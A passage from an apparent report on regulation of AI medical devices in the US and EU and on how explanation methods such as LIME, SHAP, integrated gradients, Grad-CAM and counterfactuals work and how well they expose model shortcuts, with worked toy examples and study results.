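AdvaMed and the American College of Radiology had already disagreed over whether existing rules were adequate after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. AdvaMed held that the agency's powers were sufficient, while the College wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Healthcare Dive reports that AdvaMed also warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements in a separate consultation on monitoring. If manufacturers win lighter premarket testing and also resist firm monitoring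 duties, the proposed trade would leave patients with less protection at both stages.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI medical devices under its medical device laws and will also apply the requirements of its AI Act. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if the device laws require an independent body to assess it. The high-risk class covers most diagnostic software but not the lowest-risk products, which manufacturers certify themselves.

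Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its purpose, accuracy, known risks and need for human oversight. They must also cover its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act does not ban black boxes or require SHAP values or heat maps, and it does not specify how much a hospital must understand to interpret a score.

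Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or stop the system. The ability to check an output, which can exempt software from regulation in the United States, is therefore closer to a requirement for regulated devices in Europe.

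Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain individual decisions the right to ask the deployer what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A network that reads mammograms is high-risk because it is a medical device, so its patients do not get this right. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the list, so patients it affects could have the right. Even then, the hospital would only have to explain the decision, which it might be able to do without being able to explain the model.

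The AI Act's main high-risk duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports both dates. In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of the device laws, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. Until August 2028 at the earliest, European manufacturers of AI devices therefore mainly have to comply with the existing device laws. These require clinical evidence of safety and performance but no explanation of each output.

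## How do explanation methods work?

SHAP, LIME and heat maps each explain a different aspect of a model, although European regulators name them in their texts as if they were interchangeable. Apart from attention maps, all the methods below are post-hoc. Some only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, so they work even on a purchased model whose maker keeps the files secret. Others need access to the network itself, usually to compute gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly.

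| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs for altered inputs | Each feature's weight in a simple local model | Which features matter for inputs similar to this one? |
| SHAP | Outputs for altered inputs, and a reference | Each feature's share of the output | How does the difference from the reference divide among the features? |
| Gradient saliency | Gradients | A score for each pixel | Where would a tiny change affect the output most? |
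| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a reference | Each feature's share of the output | How does the difference build up between the reference and this input? |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and the activity of an inner layer | A coarse heat map | Which regions raise the score for this class? |
| Attention map | The network's attention weights | A weight for each patch or symbol | Which parts did the network draw on most at this step? |
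| Counterfactual | Outputs for altered inputs | A similar input with a different output | What change would alter the result? |

The methods are easier to compare using an invented model that estimates the probability that a compound is toxic from two structural features, A and B. It outputs 0.10 for a compound with neither feature, 0.50 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The prediction to explain is the 0.90 for a compound with both features.

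### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
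2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random. In an image, LIME greys out the patches.
3. Run the black-box model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear one with only a few features.

The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

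L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations,

L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ lists which parts z still contains, and D is the distance between z and the original. The constant σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

The size of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. The invented compound has only four possible versions, including the original. If all four are weighted equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.55 for A and 0.25 for B. If σ is so small that the version with neither feature has almost no weight, the coefficients become 0.70 and 0.40. These equal the drops in output when A or B alone is removed from the compound, but this linear model predicts an impossible probability of −0.20 for a compound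 with neither feature.

LIME can expose shortcuts that a model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

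LIME fails if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input, or if the parts chosen for the explanation cannot express what the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Removing patches cannot reveal this rule, because the tone covers the whole picture. The same problem would arise with tissue slides if a model relied on the tint of one laboratory's stain. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model matches the black box on the altered copies and showing users the result. A reviewer could reasonably ask for this measurement with every LIME explanation.

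### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who cooperated to earn it. The features take the place of the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and a starting value. The share of feature i is

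φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over all the orders in which the features could join.

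Two features can be added in only two orders. If A is added first, the output rises by 0.40, from 0.10 to 0.50. If A is added after B, it rises by 0.70, from 0.20 to 0.90. A's share is the mean of these two changes, 0.55. B raises the output by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to the total rise of 0.80.

Lundberg and Lee list three requirements for dividing a model's output among its features. The shares should add up to the output, a missing feature's share should be zero, and a feature's share should never fall when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. Once the developer has decided how to represent missing features, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three.

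However, the SHAP shares do not show how A and B work together. Separately, the features add 0.40 and 0.10 to the output, but together they add 0.80. The extra 0.30 is an interaction, and SHAP gives half of it to each feature. A second model might output 0.10 with neither feature, 0.65 with only A, 0.35 with only B and 0.90 with both. It has no interaction, but its SHAP shares are also 0.55 and 0.25. The difference would matter to a chemist trying to make the compound safer. If the company treats any output above 0.6 as toxic, removing B is enough under the first model, where the output falls to 0.50, but not under the second, where it falls only to 0.65.

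The shares also depend on which form of the output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature, and even the signs of the shares, can differ for the same model depending on whether the explanation concerns a probability, its log-odds or a yes-or-no decision. In the invented model, with a cut-off of 0.6, only a compound with both features counts as toxic, so A and B each get half of the credit for the decision. With a cut-off of 0.4, A alone is enough and gets all of the credit.

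Calculating Shapley values exactly quickly becomes impractical, because each additional feature doubles the number of feature sets. With thirty features, there are more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on only a sample of the sets. Like LIME, it then fits a linear model to the results, but it chooses weights that make the coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

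### Simulating an absent feature

Most models cannot process an input with a missing feature, so SHAP software has to fill in a value. It can take the value from a fixed reference case, or take values from many cases in the data and average the model's outputs. The choice can change the explanation completely, as the invented model shows.

| Reference | Output for the reference | A's share | B's share |
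|---|---|---|---|
| A compound with neither feature | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| The average of all four kinds of compound, in equal numbers | 0.425 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| A compound with A only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

Each row is correct, but for a different comparison. In the last row, A's attribution is zero because the reference compound also has A. A company could remove an awkward feature from its explanation by choosing a reference that shares it, so a SHAP plot means little unless the company states the reference.

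Shares are harder to assign when features usually occur together. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output among cases that share the known features. Suppose a model uses only A and outputs 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise. Half of the training compounds have both A and B, and the other half have neither. In these data, knowing that a compound has B is as informative as knowing that it has A, so for a compound with both, each feature gets a share of 0.25, although the model ignores B. If the software fills in each unknown feature independently, A gets 0.50 and B gets nothing, but it must then run the model on compounds with A and without B, which never occur in the data.

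Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional method also gave shares to the other seven. They propose an alternative that uses a fixed reference and always gives an unused feature zero. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), however, describes the conditional form as standard and offers a newer way to estimate it. For a reviewer who wants to know whether a model uses a scanner mark, the fixed reference is the better choice, provided the model behaves sensibly on the unusual inputs this creates.

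It is even less clear what it means to remove part of a molecule. Many toxicity models take a fingerprint as input, which is a list of ones and zeros recording which small structural patterns a molecule contains. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for 5-HT2A Receptor Binding Affinity*, SHAP values are unsuitable for fingerprints because a single pattern has little intuitive meaning. Roth (2026), in *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values*, therefore divides the credit for a prediction among larger fragments that chemists recognise. A drug-like molecule usually has fewer than ten of these fragments, so the software can run the model on every combination, at most 1,024 for ten fragments.

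To remove a fragment, Roth sets its entries in the fingerprint to zero. For a network that reads the molecule as a graph, he deletes the fragment's atoms but leaves the description of their neighbours unchanged. This may leave two disconnected pieces, which he treats as model inputs, not real molecules. The baseline is an "empty" molecule with no physical meaning. Roth advises reading the size of each fragment's share relative to this baseline, but reports that reasonable changes to the baseline generally don't alter the fragments' ranking. In a test on 6,492 compounds with known results for causing mutations, the method identified known toxicophores, structures that chemists associate with toxicity.

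*Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) replaces a molecular fragment with alternative ones instead of leaving a gap. Masking causes a similar problem in images. Innani and colleagues point out that covering part of a tissue slide with a solid colour creates an artefact that does not resemble tissue, which distorts the attribution.

### Gradients and heat maps

An image has too many pixels for SHAP to try every combination. Gradients are much faster, because one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use in training, gives the gradient for every pixel at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these numbers into saliency maps. In a grey-scale image, the brightness of pixel i in the map is

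Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

where S is the network's score for a class, such as "tumour", and xᵢ is the value of the pixel. A bright spot is a place where a tiny change would alter the score a lot.

A saliency map based on gradients shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, so it can miss an input that contributed a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a simple network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would show nothing, although this input is the only reason the output is 1.

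Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input x′, such as a black image. It changes the reference gradually into the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the whole rise in the output. The shares always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the reference. Software replaces the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the shares still add up to this difference. A reviewer could easily repeat this check.

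The choice of reference matters here too. With a black image as the reference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no share, however important they are. The air around a collapsed lung looks dark on an X-ray, so a black reference would be a poor choice for explaining a model that detects collapsed lungs.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even when they use the same reference. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to the first input, because it alone limits the output, while SHAP assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

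Explanations of this kind can reveal design faults as well as shortcuts. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, integrated gradients assigned several atoms identical shares of the prediction even though their neighbours differed. The cause was an error in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

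Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses an inner layer of the network instead of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight and adds the maps together:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the score for the class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at one position, and Z is the number of positions. The weight αₖ is therefore the average effect of the pattern on the score. Suppose two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 3, the weighted sum is 1.4 and the map highlights that position. Where their values are 1 and 6, the sum is −0.7, which the formula turns into zero. The second position then looks irrelevant even though it counted against the class,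 so a Grad-CAM map for "cancer" leaves out the evidence against cancer.

The maps are also coarse. In two standard networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, each map is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Enlarging the map makes it look smoother but adds no detail. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), gives similar maps but works only for networks that average their last feature maps and pass the result straight to the output. Grad-CAM doesn't require this design, and changing a standard network to fit it raised the network's classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

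Attention maps use numbers that the network computes anyway. A slide of tissue can be too large to process in one piece, so many pathology networks cut it into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers hₖ, and combine the lists:

z = Σ aₖhₖ

The attention weights aₖ are typically positive and add up to 1. The network computes its diagnosis from z. Colouring each patch by its weight gives a heat map of the slide. Models that process text, or molecules written as strings of symbols, use similar weights to set how much each symbol draws on the others.

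An attention weight shows only how much of a patch's information goes into the sum. A patch with a weight of 0.6 may have either raised or lowered the cancer score. Sundararajan and colleagues add that an input can also affect the output by routes that bypass attention, so the weights explain the output only partly. Attention weights still look more trustworthy than a map added later, because they are part of the computation.

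### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. A good choice of d allows larger changes in features that naturally vary a lot, and favours changing only one or two of them. For a network that scored the risk of diabetes from eight variables, one result was that a person with a two-hour insulin level of 154.3 would have had a score of 0.51.

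Several counterfactuals can be true at once. With a cut-off of 0.6, removing either A or B makes the invented compound non-toxic, although SHAP gives B less than half of A's share. Someone who saw only the counterfactual that removes A might conclude that B was harmless. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several counterfactuals, and warn that a feature's absence from one is not evidence that the model doesn't use it. Their warning was about race, but it applies equally to a scanner mark.

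The search can also return impossible inputs. In one of their tests, it returned 0.3 for a variable that could only be 0 or 1. The problem is worse for molecules, which cannot contain half an atom. Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022), in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, solve it by writing the molecule in a notation in which every string of symbols describes a valid structure. Their software makes about 3,000 variants with at most two edits each, runs the model on them and keeps those with a different prediction. It then groups similar molecules together and shows the one in each group that is closest to the original. The software works with any type of model because it needs only the model's outputs.

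Wellawatte and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. For one molecule that the model predicted would stay out, removing the carboxylic acid group reversed the prediction. A chemist can use this result directly, whereas a list of SHAP values for thousands of descriptors doesn't show what to change. However, a valid structure may still be unstable or impossible to make, so as an alternative they take the variants from PubChem, a public database of known compounds.

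Counterfactuals can also show which changes would make a predicted outcome worse. *A graph neural network approach for molecule carcinogenicity prediction* gives an example in which removing an iodine atom lowered the model's predicted cancer risk and adding a nitroso group raised it. Iodine and nitroso groups are both known toxicophores.

Contrastive explanations describe both what is present in an input and what is missing from it. In *Accurate Clinical Toxicity Prediction using Multi-task Deep Neural Nets*, Sharma, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2022) looked for two kinds of structure for each molecule. A "pertinent positive" is a minimal part of the molecule that is enough to support the prediction. A "pertinent negative" is a missing part that would reverse the prediction if added. For a molecule classified as non-toxic, the explanation might be that it contains a hydroxyl group and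 lacks an aromatic amine.

They collected such structures for 9,424 correct predictions and compared them with lists of known toxicophores. Many matched, including aromatic amines. But a plain carbon fragment was among the most common explanations, probably because fingerprints contain so many such fragments. In the mouse data, structures the method linked to toxicity matched known toxicophores no more often than those it linked to safety. Matches alone are therefore weak evidence that the explanations are right. The method also doesn't show where on the molecule a missing part would have to go.

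*MPGE* (2026) adds the question of what can change in a molecule without changing the prediction. This could help a reviewer who suspects a shortcut. If a network still predicts that a compound is toxic after the supposedly toxic group is removed, the prediction must also rest on something else.

### From one output to the whole model

All of these methods explain one output at a time. The European Medicines Agency also wants explanations of the model as a whole, which developers usually build from many individual ones. For SHAP, they often average the absolute size of each feature's contribution over all cases. *Safe-by-redesign guidance for toxic industrial chemicals using explainable artificial intelligence* presents a model of the danger of inhaling industrial chemicals, with plots that rank the features for the whole model and a separate chart explaining the output for each chemical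 in the test set.

Averaging a feature's share over many cases loses information. If a feature raises the predicted risk by 0.3 for half of the patients and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, its average absolute share is 0.3, which doesn't show the direction of the effect. If a metal implant adds 0.5 to the score of 2% of patients and doesn't affect the others, its average share is only 0.01, so it would rank near the bottom. Plots that show every case as a point reveal more, but someone still has to notice the few unusual ones.

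Ribeiro and colleagues' software selects a set of cases small enough for a person to read, whose LIME explanations together cover the features that matter most often. Any collection of local explanations is still a sample, whereas in an interpretable model such as a rule list, the reviewer can read the rule that applies to each case. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

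### Attributions and causes

An attribution describes the model, not cause and effect in the world, even when it is perfectly accurate. For the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower-risk, SHAP would correctly give asthma a negative share, but it would be a serious mistake to read that share as evidence that asthma protects people with pneumonia.

Some developers state this limit. *LMF-CP*, which describes a model for predicting whether compounds cause cancer, says that SHAP shows how features contribute to the predictions but does not establish that those features cause cancer. Innani and colleagues separate two questions that people tend to merge when they read a heat map. The first is whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, which a developer can test on the model. The second is whether the region makes sense as evidence of the disease, which requires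 knowledge of pathology to judge.

Counterfactuals are the easiest to misread because they sound like advice. The diabetes network would score a person differently if their insulin level were different, but a treatment that changed the level would not necessarily change the person's risk. Wachter and colleagues deliberately use no causal model and treat the variables as independent, even though age, body mass index and the number of pregnancies are related.

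Wellawatte and colleagues summarise their example by saying that the molecule would cross into the brain if it lost its carboxylic acid group. Their calculation shows only that the model would predict this. The claim may well be true, since chemists have other reasons to think that such groups keep molecules out of the brain. Confirming it would require making the altered molecule and testing whether it enters the brain.

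## Are the explanations faithful, and do they help reviewers?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. This is hard to check because people need explanations when they don't know what a deep network computed. Even a faithful explanation can be of little use if readers still accept the model's wrong answers. Researchers therefore test faithfulness with experiments on models and usefulness with experiments on people.

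### Scrambling the model

One of the best-known tests of faithfulness is to destroy what a network has learned and check whether its saliency maps change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training answers but could only guess on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

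Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. On an X-ray, such a map could trace the ribs and heart neatly regardless of what the network had learned.

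After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. But the map also has signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. These lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, which someone judging the map by eye could have missed.

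Passing the tests shows that a saliency map depends on the model, but not that it is correct. Failing is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed once the images contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that the numerical comparisons and the visual impression led to different conclusions for some methods in the original study. These experiments used older image networks and did not cover LIME or SHAP, but a company could easily repeat the tests on its own model.

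### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on the same outputs. One of their measures was

feature agreement = (number of features that appear in both top-k lists) / k

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when both used the same image patches. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001.

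Feature agreement can look high simply because the lists being compared include most of the features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on one dataset that had only seven. Any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and two random lists share 3.6 on average, which gives a feature agreement of 0.71. If a company reported 70% agreement between SHAP and LIME on such a model, that would be no better than chance.

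Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things about the model. Agreement does not prove that they are right, since similar methods, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, can share the same faults.

Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had come across explanation methods that disagreed in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A company could therefore choose the most sensible-looking explanation in good faith, and the regulator might never see the others.

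### Deleting the important features

If a feature matters to a model, removing it should change the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures based on this idea. Comprehensiveness is how much the output drops when the top-rated features are removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is how much the output drops when only those features are kept, and should be small.

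An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose either of two chemical groups is enough to make a model predict toxicity, and a compound has both. An explanation that names only one group gets a perfect sufficiency score, because that group alone keeps the prediction unchanged. Its comprehensiveness score is zero, because the other group keeps the prediction unchanged when the named group is removed.

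Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures and a third, called infidelity, can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average of

(predicted change − actual change)²

over a chosen set of alterations to the input. For an explanation that gives each feature a share, the predicted change is the sum of the shares of the removed features.

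The invented toxicity model shows how much the choice of alterations matters. For the compound with both features, the table compares the actual drops in the model's output with the drops predicted by the SHAP shares and the LIME coefficients. The LIME figures are for a very small neighbourhood.

| Removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by SHAP | Drop predicted by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
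| B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

LIME does better than SHAP if the test removes one feature at a time, with an infidelity of 0 against 0.0225. If all three rows count equally, SHAP does better, because its infidelity is 0.015 and LIME's is 0.03. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must justify their choice of test by what the explanation is supposed to show. For example, a chemist who can change only one feature of the compound should care about the first two rows.

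Deletion also creates inputs unlike those in the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how this affects accuracy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the original network's unfamiliarity with altered photographs rather than from the loss of information.

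"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It involves replacing the pixels that an explanation method rates highest in all the training and test images, training new networks on the altered images and measuring the loss of accuracy. Removing the pixels rated highest by gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image, clearly did better than random removal.

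For a regulator, ROAR's drawback is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one under review. If two marks on an X-ray identify the hospital, an explanation may correctly pick out the one that the original network used. When that mark is removed, the retrained network can use the other and remain accurate, so the explanation scores poorly even though it was correct. A poor score is therefore weak evidence against an explanation of a specific locked model.

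### Models with known rules

A more direct test uses a model whose rule the researchers already know. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, labelled 50,000 real molecules by seven simple rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. They trained graph networks, which read a molecule as atoms and bonds, and the best network learned most of the rules almost perfectly. To check that it used the intended atoms, the researchers replaced those atoms with carbon. Its F1 score, which accounts for false alarms and missed cases, fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, a double-ring structure.

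They then checked whether each explanation method ranked the right atoms highest when the pattern was present and singled out no atoms when it was absent. The table gives averages over the tasks for some of the methods.

| Method | Pattern present: AUC for finding its atoms | Pattern absent: share of molecules with no atom singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.85 | 51% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 39% |
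| Shapley value sampling | 0.83 | 48% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 68% |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 94% |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 98% |

The methods that were best at finding a pattern also tended to highlight atoms in molecules without it. Integrated gradients did this in 61% of such molecules. A toxicologist who saw a highlighted fragment could easily take it for a structural alert. However, a trained network may be more sensitive to some atoms than others even when the rule treats them alike, so some of these highlights may be faithful to the network.

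In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by setting the weights by hand. They built networks to detect 14 molecular patterns, tested them on millions of molecules and found no errors. Each network had two versions, which differed only in how the last step combined the atoms' values. Integrated gradients ranked the pattern's atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 patterns in one version, but for only one in the other. Two networks can thus make the same classifications and still get explanations of very different quality.

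"Perfectly" is a demanding standard, since one mistake in thousands of molecules means failure. But for one pattern, integrated gradients made mistakes in about 15% of molecules, even in the more favourable version. Matuszek and colleagues caution that hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but not how common it is in trained networks. They advise against using the benchmark to rank methods.

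Other recent tests find that the best method depends on the model and the data. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested six decision models that read text, using planted rules. When any one of several triggers was enough to produce a decision, only 49% of the features that LIME rated highest were real triggers, compared with at least 97% for Kernel SHAP. On tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best under all conditions, and warns against choosing one by reputation. Knowing that an explanation came from SHAP or LIME therefore gives little assurance that it is accurate for a particular model.

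### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

Reviewers most need explanations to reveal shortcuts they have not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can do this by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time.

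Attribution maps could reveal that a network used a visible tag or stripe as a shortcut, if the person checking knew what to look for and examined images that contained it. They worked less well when the shortcut was a blurred background. For images without the shortcut, the maps from faulty and sound networks were too similar to tell the networks apart reliably. The maps also produced false alarms by highlighting a tag that the network did not use.

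Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation effectively exposed the faulty models to participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Attribution maps did not help even those who had been warned. For them, the only effective explanation was one that measures a model's reliance on a named concept, such as stripes, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.

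Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, and then trained a classifier to tell which kind of network an explanation came from. On simple images of shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of heat maps when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the image being explained did not contain the shortcut.

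This is good evidence that the heat maps contained information about the shortcuts. But the classifier had learned from many networks with the same shortcut, and a reviewer with one submitted model would not have those examples. The study therefore does not show how to find an unknown shortcut.

The case for attribution methods is stronger where imperfect explanations have exposed gross errors. LIME showed that a text classifier relied on message headers, and saliency maps pointed DeGrave and colleagues to the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Neither explanation had to be right about every word or pixel, because people could recognise the problem and test it by altering the input. A highlighted scanner label is therefore a good reason to investigate, even if it may be a false alarm. A map with nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the methods often miss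 shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Innani and colleagues write that explainability contributes strongly to trust, especially in early adoption and regulatory review. But more trust is an improvement only when the model is right. Explanations cause over-reliance if they make people accept wrong outputs more readily.

The largest experiment on this question in this report is from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. They first assessed two patients without AI, then six with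 AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (95% CI 0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
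| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero or slightly harmful. Even a 7.2-point improvement would recover less than two thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model. There is little sign in the data that explanations increased over-reliance, but they did not protect clinicians from the biased model.

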